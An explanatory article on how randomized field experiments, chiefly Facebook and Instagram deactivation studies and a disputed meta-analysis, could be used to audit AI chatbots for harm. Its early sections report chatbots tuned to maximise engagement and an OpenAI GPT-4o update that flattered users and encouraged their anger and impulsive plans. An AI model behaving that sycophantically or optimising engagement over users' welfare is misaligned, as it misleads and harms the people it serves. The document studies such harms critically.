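# Lessons from social media field experiments for detecting harm from AI systems

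## Why harm from optimizing systems is hard to see, and what a field experiment measures

Social media feeds and AI chatbots are both optimizing systems, meaning software that a company adjusts, by training or testing, to raise a measured quantity such as clicks, time spent or approval ratings. Researchers disagree about whether such systems harm their users. Many of the suspected harms would be gradual, or small for any one person, and people's moods and opinions also shift for other reasons. A field experiment can separate a product's effect from those other causes by randomly assigning people to different conditions in their ordinary lives. Researchers have paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram, switched feed algorithms on and off, and re-ranked the posts that people see. Since 2025 they have run comparable trials with chatbots. Auditors from outside a company could use the same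 designs to test its deployed AI models for harm.

### Tuning to a proxy

A feed algorithm is the program that selects and orders the posts each user sees. The one on X (formerly Twitter) predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results to get a ranking score. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), based on code X had just published, listed weights of about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If only likes and replies counted, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply would score 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 and rank higher, even if the reply was likely to be angry. X revises these weights often. By December 2026 a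 like was worth 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user, Mick.

Developers can tune a chatbot in a similar way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this for an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The team started with a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. In one version, they labeled a chatbot reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. They used these labels to train a reward model, a second program that predicts whether a candidate reply will keep the user talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without the reward model, and the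 share of users who came back on later days was more than 30% higher. The team also proposed tracking star ratings and how often users asked for a new reply. None of these measures shows how users were doing in the rest of their lives.

Predicted replies and conversation length are proxy objectives, meaning quantities a company can measure and raise that stand in for something harder to measure, such as whether the product is good for the person using it. The usual proxy is engagement, or measured use of the product, which includes time spent, clicks, likes, replies and return visits. Engagement is often a reasonable proxy because people return to things that help them, but people also have conflicting wants. Someone who meant to stay for ten minutes and stayed for an hour leaves the same log as someone who wanted to stay for the hour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022)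 models this conflict mathematically and concludes that engagement matches users' real interests on some platforms but not others, depending on the content.

The gap can widen once creators respond to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyzes a model in which creators compete for places in a feed. Suppose all users are alike and would get some value from a post even if its creator made no special effort. Ranking by engagement then leaves users worse off than showing posts at random, because creators add attention-grabbing tricks until the posts are worth nothing to them. With two types of user, ranking by engagement can leave users better or worse off than random posts. The model shows that this harm is possible, but finding out whether it happens on a given platform requires data.

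Something like this seems to have happened on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that asked 715 X users about their values and compared their answers with two feeds, one of posts from accounts they followed and one assembled by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values. Replies appear to be the main reason. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often reply to what annoys them, and the algorithm seems to learn more from a reply than from a like. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the program predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier said X cut the problem by an order of magnitude when it gave far more weight to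 predicted replies on friends' posts. All this could happen without anyone at X wanting to make users angry. However, a clash with users' stated values doesn't measure their well-being, and some may be glad to see an opposing view.

Optimizing chatbots for users' approval can go wrong in the same way as optimizing for engagement. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the developer's software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter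 or validate the user when this is not warranted. The updated model encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days.

### Complaints, cases and correlations

Users notice some of this. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, several participants called the chatbot a "yes-man", and one wished that it would fight back a little. An auditor can use such complaints to decide where to look, but not to measure how common the problem is or whether it leaves people worse off. The complaints also leave out everyone who enjoys the flattery. Users are even less likely to report manipulation, because people rarely complain about what they haven't understood. Manipulation here means influence that exploits a weakness in someone's judgment and that the person would reject if they understood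 it.

Single cases offer more detail, but they lack a comparison. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people caught up in delusions during long exchanges with chatbots, some of which ran to tens of thousands of messages within months. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both written more and turned romantic. We also can't tell from the logs what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

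Comparing many heavy users of an app with many light ones doesn't show whether the app harms them, because the two groups differ to begin with. For example, an app might have 1,000 users and no effect on any of them. Say 200 users are lonely and rate their lives 4 out of 10 on average, while the other 800 average 7. If 60% of the lonely users but only 10% of the others use the app heavily, the heavy users are 120 lonely people and 80 others, with an average rating of 5.2. The light users average 6.7. A survey would find a gap of 1.5 points between heavy and light users, even though the app caused none of it.

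Following people over time only partly separates a chatbot's effects from other explanations for low well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tracked users of companion chatbots and adjusted for their initial well-being. People who used the chatbots more intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being later (the estimated indirect associations were between −0.02 and −0.03). The adjustment rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that heavier users were already doing worse at the start. But a divorce or job loss between the two surveys could still both lower someone's well-being and lead them to use the chatbot more often.

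### Random assignment

Suppose a coin flip decides who keeps an app and who gives it up. Both groups will then have roughly equal shares of lonely people, people about to lose their jobs, and people with any other trait, including traits no survey measured. If the groups' average well-being later differs by more than chance can explain, the assignment caused the difference.

Researchers usually express that difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on the outcome. If life-satisfaction scores have an SD of 2 points and the average rises by 0.2 points, the effect size is 0.1 SD. Researchers commonly call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, caution that these labels depend on the field. For a bell-shaped outcome, a gain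 of 0.2 SD would lift a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.06 SD would lift them to about the 52nd.

Some participants ignore their assignment. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. If 100 of the 1,000 people told to quit an app keep opening it, the analyst still counts all 1,000 in the quitting group. Leaving out those 100 would bias the comparison, since people who cannot stay away probably differ from people who can. Including them makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on those who quit. If quitting raises well-being by 0.10 SD among the 900 who comply and the other 100 are unaffected, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.09 SD.

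Chance also makes every estimate uncertain. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For example, an estimate of 0.05 SD with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11 is compatible with a slight loss, no change, or a gain of about twice the estimate.

Random assignment does not prevent two other problems, demand effects and interference. A demand effect occurs when people's guesses about what the researchers expect change their answers. For example, someone paid to quit Instagram might report feeling happier because they think the researchers expect it. Interference occurs when one person's assignment affects another person's outcome. If half of a group of friends leaves an app, the friends who stay have less to read there. Researchers can reduce interference by assigning whole groups of friends to the same condition, but members of a group resemble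 one another, so each adds less information. With groups of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 within groups, a study needs nearly twice as many participants, according to the formula that Naqvi and colleagues give.

Randomization also doesn't help if nobody measures the harm. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI had run an A/B test, a random comparison of two versions of a product. The result looked good because users who tried the new version liked it. The test tracked thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and flattery can improve all of those. Some expert testers had sensed that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Companies run A/B tests all the time, as *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) points out, so the random assignment an auditor would want often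 exists already. That paper's own experiment tested a chatbot tuned to a mix of behaviors chosen to reflect users' longer-term welfare, under a rule that the experiment would end if distress or complaints rose.

### Product, algorithm or behavior

What an experiment can find depends on what the comparison group gets. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a set time and compare them with users who carry on. This measures the effect of the whole product, from friends' messages to advertisements, relative to whatever people do with the time instead. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers keep everyone on the platform and give some users a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Chai used the same design when it tested its chatbot with and without the reward model and measured engagement. To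 measure the effect of one behavior of the algorithm, researchers change only that behavior, for instance by moving hostile posts down the feed or by making a chatbot less sycophantic while keeping it equally capable.

The answers can differ. A chatbot could help people overall by answering their questions about health and money, even if its flattery harms them. An experiment that took the chatbot away would then find that people were worse off without it, and would miss the harm from flattery. Narrower comparisons reveal more about causes but tend to find smaller differences. In health professions education, Naqvi and colleagues report typical effects of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations when researchers compare a teaching method with no teaching, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two methods. The figures for feeds and chatbots may differ, but comparing two versions of one product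 should also tend to show smaller effects than comparing the product with nothing.

### How many people a study needs

A study needs a large sample to detect a small effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and use a 5% two-sided test. With that test, if there were no effect, luck alone would produce a "significant" difference in one direction or the other 5% of the time.

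The required number follows from these two choices. With n people in each of two equal groups, the typical chance error in the difference between their averages (the standard error) is √(2/n) SD. An estimate passes the test if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. Setting the effect d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

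n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² people per group.

*The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives the squared sum as 7.849, and twice that is 15.7. The rule divides 15.7 by the square of the effect size, so halving the effect quadruples the required sample. An effect of 0.2 SD requires about 390 people per group (15.7 / 0.04). An effect of 0.06 SD requires about 4,360 per group (15.7 / 0.0036), or more than 8,700 in total, before allowing for dropouts.

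If a study that falls well short of these numbers reaches significance, it has probably exaggerated the effect, because only an overestimate could have passed the test. More often, it finds nothing significant, and readers mistake this for evidence of no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* describes a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

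"No significant effect" means "no effect" only if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. If an experiment with 390 people per group finds a difference of zero, its 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.14 SD, so a harm of 0.1 SD remains quite possible. With 4,360 people per group, the interval shrinks to about ±0.04 SD, and a difference of zero would be good evidence against an average harm of 0.06 SD. A minority could still be suffering more than the average suggests.

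Statistical methods cannot determine which effects are large enough to matter. Naqvi and colleagues note that on many health questionnaires, patients can perceive a change of about half a standard deviation. That would be a very lenient threshold for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because a much smaller average shift could mean many people pushed into real difficulty. Whoever runs the experiment has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, and that choice largely determines the study's cost.

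## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. They recruited through Facebook ads that promised $30 in gift cards for a study of internet browsing. The ads did not say that the study was about Facebook, since saying so might have attracted people who already wanted to quit. About 1.9 million users saw the ads and 32,201 clicked. The researchers kept only people who reported using Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and 2,743 of them got as far as being offered payment to leave Facebook.

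### Naming a price

Before making the offer, the researchers asked each person for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer had already drawn a price for that person. If the price was higher than the person's figure, the person had to deactivate and would receive the full price. If it was lower, they could keep their account active and got nothing.

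Under these rules, people do best by stating the lowest amount they would accept. Suppose someone would quit for $60 but no less. If they ask for $120, they miss out on an offer of $102. Asking for $30 would not raise their payment, because the computer sets it, and they might have to quit for $40.

The computer offered $102 to about a third of the participants and $0 to nearly all the rest. The researchers then analyzed only the 61% who had asked for less than $102. Everyone in this group was willing to leave for $102, and the computer chose at random who got that offer. That left 580 people in the treatment group and 1,081 in the control group.

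Checking compliance was easy because a deactivated account has no public profile page. The researchers' software tried to load each treated user's page about four times a day and emailed the user if the account was active. Treated users' accounts were deactivated in 90% of checks, compared with 2% for the controls. Treated users could still use Messenger, Facebook's chat service.

### Four weeks without Facebook

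People who left gained about an hour a day. They said they spent more time watching television alone, on other solitary activities away from screens, and with friends and family. They also reported spending less time on other social media and websites. However, when researchers asked them to name friends they had met in person in the past week, they did not name significantly more than the control group did.

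An index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction improved by 0.12 SD, anxiety by 0.10, depression by 0.09 and happiness by 0.08. These results came from a survey about the past four weeks. Answers to daily text messages asking how people felt at that moment showed gains of only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, none of them significant. People may have felt better about the month in retrospect than they did while living through it, or the text message answers may have been too noisy to detect a small change.

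The effects also varied a lot from person to person. One participant said they had been less stressed and more focused on their own life. Another, who spent a lot of time alone and relied on Facebook for company, felt cut off. In the survey data, though, people who were already happy and had busy social lives offline gained less from leaving, so lonely people may have had more to gain on average.

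Leaving Facebook also made people less informed. They spent 15% less time on the news, and an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. On a quiz about recent events, the control group averaged 7.26 correct answers out of 10, and the treated group averaged 0.14 fewer. Political polarization fell by 0.16 SD on an index of seven measures. The gap between the average Democrat's and average Republican's opinions on policy issues was about 8% smaller in the treated group. Dislike of the other party did not fall significantly.

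Many people did not go back to their old habits after the four weeks. A week after the experiment ended, 11% of the treated group still had their accounts switched off, compared with 3% of the controls. About a month after it ended, the treated group reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes a day less than the controls, a drop of 23%, which almost exactly matched the cut they had said they were planning. But among iPhone owners, who could read the true figure off their phones, the drop was only 8% and not significant. iPhone owners may have behaved differently, but some of the others may have reported what they had intended to do rather than what they did.

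### Does use prove benefit?

Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. On this view, someone who spends an hour a day on an app must find it worth the time, and the payment they would need to give it up measures how much they benefit. The median participant in the 2018 experiment wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. The mean was $180 after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users. Multiplying that mean by 172 million American users gives a benefit of $31 billion every four weeks. If this reasoning is right, a company that maximizes engagement is doing roughly what its users want.

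Allcott and colleagues tested whether people already knew what life without Facebook was like by asking for a price twice more. In October, just after people learned whether they would be paid to leave, the researchers asked how much money they would need to stay off Facebook for a second period, weeks five to eight. In November, when the treated group had been off Facebook for four weeks, the researchers asked everyone again about the same period. If people had already known this, the treated group's price should have changed by the same amount as the control group's. It fell by $14 to $18 relative to the control group's, or up to about 14%.

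So some people had probably overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. Habit could produce the same pattern. Smokers would also want money to give up cigarettes for a month, partly to make up for the discomfort of stopping. In either case, the price people name before a break overstates what the product is worth to them, and the time they spend on it could overstate its worth too.

Still, the price fell by only 14%. About 80% of the treated group said deactivating had been good for them, yet as a group they still wanted substantial sums to do it again. Allcott and colleagues do not say which answer to believe, and both are open to doubt. People care about things that a mood survey misses, such as hearing about a cousin's wedding or organizing a charity event. But the prices were also easy to influence. Right after hearing the $102 offer, the treated group asked for much more for the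 second four weeks than they had for the first. Some of them dreaded eight weeks in a row, but the researchers think the offer itself had also raised their figures. In another survey the paper cites, the median respondent wanted $59 a month to give up Facebook but would have paid only $1 a month to keep it.

Researchers can measure how much money people would want for leaving a platform without paying everyone. For *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), respondents accepted or refused each of a list of cash offers to give up Instagram for a month, and the researchers promised to carry out one of these choices for one respondent in 200. This is much cheaper than a deactivation experiment, but because almost nobody leaves, it measures only what people expect to lose.

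### Five extra weeks

Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team ran a similar experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid for the study and some of its staff worked on it, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to people's moods. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results.

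Meta placed invitations to the study at the top of users' feeds. The researchers ran two parallel experiments, one with 19,857 Facebook users and one with 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the other 73%, the controls, $25 to stay away for one week. Each treated person cost six times as much as a control, so making the treatment group smaller than the control group gave more precision for the same budget.

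The researchers also paid the controls to leave, so that everyone would go through the same steps and see themselves as part of a study about leaving social media. This reduced the risk of demand effects and made the two groups less likely to drop out at different rates. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a study that paid people to stop using AI, also paid its controls the equivalent of one day at the treatment group's weekly rate.

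With this design, the 2020 experiment measures only the effect of five extra weeks away, not the full six. Both groups left on September 23. The controls returned on September 30 and the treated group on November 4, the day after the election. If most of the benefit of leaving came in the first week and then lasted, both groups would have gotten it and the comparison would miss it. If the first few days are the hardest, the comparison would miss that difficulty too.

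The final survey asked people how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.09), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Researchers disagree about whether effects of this size matter.

These figures estimate the effect on someone whom the money persuaded to stay away completely. On a typical day during the five weeks, 15–20% of the treated group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the controls, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups. The payment cut normal use by about 87% on Facebook and 89% on Instagram, so the intention-to-treat effects, which are not scaled up, would be about 0.052 and 0.037 SD.

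The Instagram result is also less certain than the Facebook one. Taken alone, it has a p-value of 0.016, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.6% of the time if leaving Instagram had no effect. But the researchers had planned to test 61 outcomes, most of them political. With that many tests at the 5% level, about three would come out "significant" by chance, on average, even if leaving changed nothing. After a correction for this, the Instagram figure rises to 0.14, above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance, while the corrected Facebook figure is 0.002.

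Someone who set out to learn only about Instagram and mood could reasonably use the uncorrected figure. Either way, the sample was barely large enough. The Instagram experiment had 13,480 people finish, split 27 to 73, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.054 SD, before any gain from adjusting for people's earlier answers. By the same calculation, the 2018 experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or larger, so its estimate of 0.09 SD may well have been too high.

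The team also looked for groups who gained more than others. The clearest case was women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 SD when they left Instagram. The estimates for young men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large and not significant. On Facebook, the gains were larger for people over 35 than for younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not correct for the number of groups examined. A test of whether the four Instagram groups differed gave a p-value of 0.062. The Instagram finding fits a common worry about the app's effect on young women and is a good reason to run another experiment on them, but it doesn't establish that Instagram harms them more than others.

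The 2018 experiment relied on participants' memory to measure their use after the break, so it left open whether they had really cut back. Meta's logs show that between the end of the paid break and late December, the treated groups spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the controls. A break from these platforms does seem to lead people to use them less, which suggests that their earlier use was not exactly what they wanted.

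### Where the time went

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes because they spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Leaving Instagram cut use of its app by 20 minutes a day and did not significantly change total time on apps.

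This differs from 2018, when people said they had spent less time online altogether. They were answering from memory and may have been wrong. Some may also have avoided apps such as Spotify because logging in through Facebook would have reactivated their Facebook accounts. And in the fall of 2020, people had fewer places to go because of the pandemic.

The 2020 experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with other apps rather than with time off the phone. That matters for interpreting the small effects. If every feed of short videos made people equally anxious, someone who swapped Instagram for TikTok would be just as anxious as before, and the experiment would find no harm from Instagram. The same problem would arise if an auditor paid people to give up one chatbot and they switched to another. Without tracking data, the auditor would not know they had switched.

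### What correlations would have shown

Both experiments also let the researchers check what they would have concluded without random assignment. In 2018, they compared the well-being of heavier and lighter Facebook users before the experiment began. Scaled to the same amount of use, the difference was 0.23 SD, more than twice the experimental estimate of 0.09 SD. Adjusting for income, age and other traits closed only part of the gap between the two estimates.

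Allcott and colleagues used the 2020 data to compare different users while adjusting for their traits, and to follow the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that were off in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign, so researchers can't correct such correlations by dividing them by a fixed factor. A company's records of who uses its product most, even when linked to surveys of how those people feel, could thus make a harmful product look beneficial or a beneficial one look harmful.

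### Political effects

The researchers designed the 2020 experiment mainly to study politics, and most of the political effects were close to zero. Leaving either platform did not significantly change how people felt about the other party, their views on policy issues, or their trust in the fairness of the election. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction for policy views and trust in the election's fairness, and changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points for turnout. Any average effects of five weeks away were therefore probably small.

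People who left the platforms took part in politics less, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Those who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 SD, as in the 2018 experiment. They seemed slightly better at telling true claims from false ones that were circulating online, such as the claim that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots, but that gain was 0.042 SD and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

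The most striking estimate concerns votes for Donald Trump. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to −0.005. That equals 13 of every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden, which could decide a close election. The p-value is 0.015 for this result taken alone but 0.076 after correction, which is above the team's threshold of 0.05.

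Zero lies outside the uncorrected interval, so it would be wrong to conclude that Facebook had no effect on votes. But leaving Facebook barely changed how favorably people viewed Trump, which is another reason to doubt the estimate. Given how closely favorability and voting are related, Allcott and colleagues calculate that a change this small would normally lower the vote score by about 0.008. That is less than a third of the drop they found, so luck may have inflated the estimate.

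The two experiments found different effects on polarization. In 2018, leaving Facebook made people's views on policy less partisan by about 0.10 SD, but in 2020 the researchers could rule out an effect even half that size. They suggest that people hear about politics everywhere during a presidential election, so giving up one source makes less difference. They also asked about different issues in the two years. An experiment in one election season is a poor guide to the next, even on the same platform. Meta has reduced the amount of politics in its feeds since 2020, and it made temporary changes to them during the 2020 campaign.

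### Who took part, and what they reported

Roughly 2 in 1,000 of the Facebook users Meta invited and 6 in 1,000 of the Instagram users ended up in the 2020 experiment. The researchers weighted the results to match each platform's users on race, education, party and how much they used the platform. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a long-standing wish to quit.

Both experiments also left out people who wanted more money than the studies would pay. In 2018, this excluded the 39% who valued Facebook most. Some of them may depend on it to run a business or keep in touch with family abroad, and would suffer without it. Others may be the most hooked and have the most to gain from leaving. Among the 2018 participants, leaving had similar effects on almost every outcome whether people had asked for more money or less. This is mildly reassuring, but someone who asks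 for $90 may have little in common with someone who wants $500.

Demand effects are hard to rule out when the main outcomes are people's own reports of how they feel. Asked at the end of the 2018 experiment whether the study had an agenda, about 62% of participants thought it had none or were not sure. Participants who suspected the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad showed no larger effects than the rest. In 2020, asking the control group to leave for a week gave some further protection. But people in the treated group still knew they had given something up for six weeks, and some may have wanted to feel it had been worth it.

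The treated group also received $125 more than the controls, which might itself have cheered people up. The money probably had little effect, since an extra $10,000 of yearly income was associated with only 0.027 SD higher well-being in the 2018 data. An unexpected payment may lift people's mood more than steady income does, though probably not for long.

Another threat is attrition, the loss of participants before the final survey. If the people who felt worst without Facebook had quit the study, the treated group would look happier than it was. Allcott and colleagues note in an appendix that an earlier experiment lost 12% of its treated group and 26% of its controls, and that several others dropped everyone who failed to stay away. Their own 2018 experiment lost only 7 of 580 treated participants and 17 of 1,081 controls.

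In 2020, 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample did not finish the study. On both platforms, the treated group was about two percentage points more likely to finish than the controls. To test how much this could bias the results, the researchers removed the happiest members of the treated group until the response rates matched, then repeated the analysis removing the unhappiest instead. Leaving Facebook still improved people's emotional state in both analyses. For Instagram, the lower of the two estimates was slightly below zero.

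The treated group also tended to answer the final survey sooner. This could have affected the results because news outlets declared Biden the winner a few days after the survey opened, which cheered up Democrats and disappointed Republicans. Adjusting for response date made little difference to the estimates for emotional state.

Neither experiment can show what happens over years. In the 2018 text message data, the benefit of leaving did not appear to grow from week to week, but none of the weekly estimates was significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a slow trend. An effect that takes a year to build up would be barely detectable in five weeks. And if years on a platform had already damaged someone's friendships or concentration, a month away might not repair them.

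### One person leaves, and friends stay

Each participant left while nearly everyone they knew stayed. Someone who quits alone misses out on the invitations and jokes their friends share on the platform. If a whole group of friends quit together, they might find other ways to meet, and each might gain more than the experiments suggest. People who quit together might also gain less, for instance if a support group for a rare disease disbanded because its members had nowhere else to gather.

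Facebook opened to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005. According to a study that Allcott and colleagues discuss, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook reached their college. This is the effect of a whole campus joining at about the same time, and it is somewhat larger than the effect of one person leaving in 2020. But Facebook had no news feed in its early years, so it was a very different product from the one people left in 2020.

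Friends who stay also make the prices people name harder to interpret. A student might want $100 to leave Instagram mainly because being the only one not on it is unpleasant, so the $100 partly measures a problem that Instagram creates. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with college students, using real payments. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm each platform does to people who don't use it, the net benefit turned negative. Some active users would prefer a world without the platform, even though they would want money to leave it on their own.

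## The dispute over how large the effects are

In the two Facebook experiments by Allcott and colleagues, leaving the site improved people's well-being by 0.09 SD in 2018 and their emotional state by 0.06 SD in 2020. Other researchers have run dozens of smaller trials in which people, mostly college students and young adults, cut down on social media or gave it up. Averaging these trials in a meta-analysis should give a more reliable estimate than any one of them. But the meta-analyses have produced conflicting results, and the dispute over the first one shows how much the average depends on the data included.

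### Twenty-seven experiments, one average

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published that first meta-analysis in early 2024. Its best-known critics are Zach Rausch, David Stein and Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* argues that heavy social media use causes anxiety and depression in teenagers. Their series of posts, After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), reports that Ferguson combined 27 experiments. In most of them, researchers asked people to use less social media, or none, for between one day and ten weeks. Six were laboratory studies in which people spent up to half an hour on a site such as Facebook. For each experiment, Ferguson averaged the effects on outcomes such as depression, loneliness and life satisfaction into one number, which was positive if social media looked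 harmful.

The overall average was 0.088 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval included zero, Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that cutting down would improve teenagers' mental health. In a since-deleted tweet, he wrote that it "has NO impact on mental health". The result doesn't support that, because an interval that reaches 0.197 includes effects three times as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found in 2020.

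Rausch and Haidt objected that Ferguson had averaged short trials with long ones. Heavy users may go through withdrawal when they stop, they argued, so people in a one-day trial could feel worse even if a longer break would help them. They sorted the trials by length, using Ferguson's numbers. The ten that lasted at least two weeks had an average effect of 0.20 SD in favor of cutting down. Seven one-week trials averaged 0.04, and four shorter ones averaged −0.17. Withdrawal would explain this pattern, but people might also feel worse on the first day because they miss something they enjoy.

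### The alleged errors

Stein, an independent researcher, reviewed the 27 studies and found what he considered serious mistakes. The biggest disagreement concerns a laboratory study by Lepp and Barkley. Forty students each spent half an hour on social media, half an hour studying, half an hour on a treadmill and half an hour sitting in a quiet room. Their mood worsened on social media, but it worsened more in the quiet room. Ferguson treated the quiet room as the control condition and gave the study a score of −0.365, the strongest result in favor of social media among the 27. Stein thought sitting in the quiet room was itself an unpleasant task, and Lepp agreed. Stein replaced the score with +0.27, according to After Babel.

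Neither number is satisfactory, and it would have been better to leave the Lepp study out. Ferguson's number compares social media use with sitting in silence, which few people would do if they put down their phones, so it makes social media look better than it should. Stein's number is the change in mood from before to after, with no comparison group. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* shows why that is a problem. People in that trial who gave up Instagram for a week felt better than they had at the start, but people who kept using it improved about as much.

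Other charges are easier to settle. Ferguson recorded the sample of a one-day trial as the 600 people who enrolled, although only 297 finished and were included in the original analysis. He counted the 40 students in the Lepp study as 80, which he later acknowledged was a mistake. He also included two studies that broke his own rule that a study must examine time spent on social media, and both counted in favor of social media. In one, high school students went without their phones for a school day, and in the other, people posted more status updates than usual.

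Ferguson's score for one German trial depends partly on judgment. The trial, in which some participants cut their social media use by half an hour a day for two weeks, reported less depression and more life satisfaction, but Ferguson scored it as zero. According to After Babel, when Rausch and Haidt asked why, he replied that most differences between the groups were not significant and that the averages had nearly converged six months later. Those reasons don't justify a zero, because a nonsignificant difference still has a size, and Ferguson used such differences for other studies.

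Replacing the Lepp score alone moves the average to 0.106 SD, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.210, which just excludes zero. Making all of Stein's main corrections gives 0.146 (0.048 to 0.244). The corrections make the result statistically significant, but they raise the estimate by only 0.06 SD, and most of the old interval overlaps with the new one. All the corrections also moved the average in the direction the critics favored. Ferguson may have erred mostly in one direction, or the critics may have looked harder for mistakes that hurt their case. A neutral party would have to recalculate every score to find out.

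### A statistician's objections to both sides

Matthew Jané, a graduate student who works on meta-analysis, tried to do that. He had first criticized Rausch and Haidt for giving every trial equal weight, however small, and for reporting no confidence intervals. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, explains the method that he and Ferguson both used, called a random-effects model. It assumes that each study has its own true effect, because studies differ in their participants and methods, and it estimates the average of those effects. Each study's weight is

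weight = 1 / (τ² + v),

where v is the study's own chance error, expressed as a variance, and τ² is how much the true effects vary from study to study.

Jané estimated τ² at 0.056 for Ferguson's data. The 2018 Facebook experiment, with 1,661 people, had a v of 0.0024, which gives it a weight of about 17. A study with 86 people had a v of 0.048 and a weight of about 9.6. If the true effect were the same everywhere, τ² would be zero and the Facebook experiment would count 20 times as much as the small one. With Jané's estimate, it counts less than twice as much, so small trials can largely determine the average.

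In his reanalysis, Jané also estimated that 95% of the true effects lie between −0.41 and 0.59 SD. Even if the average effect is close to zero, some kinds of break may do people considerable good and others may do harm.

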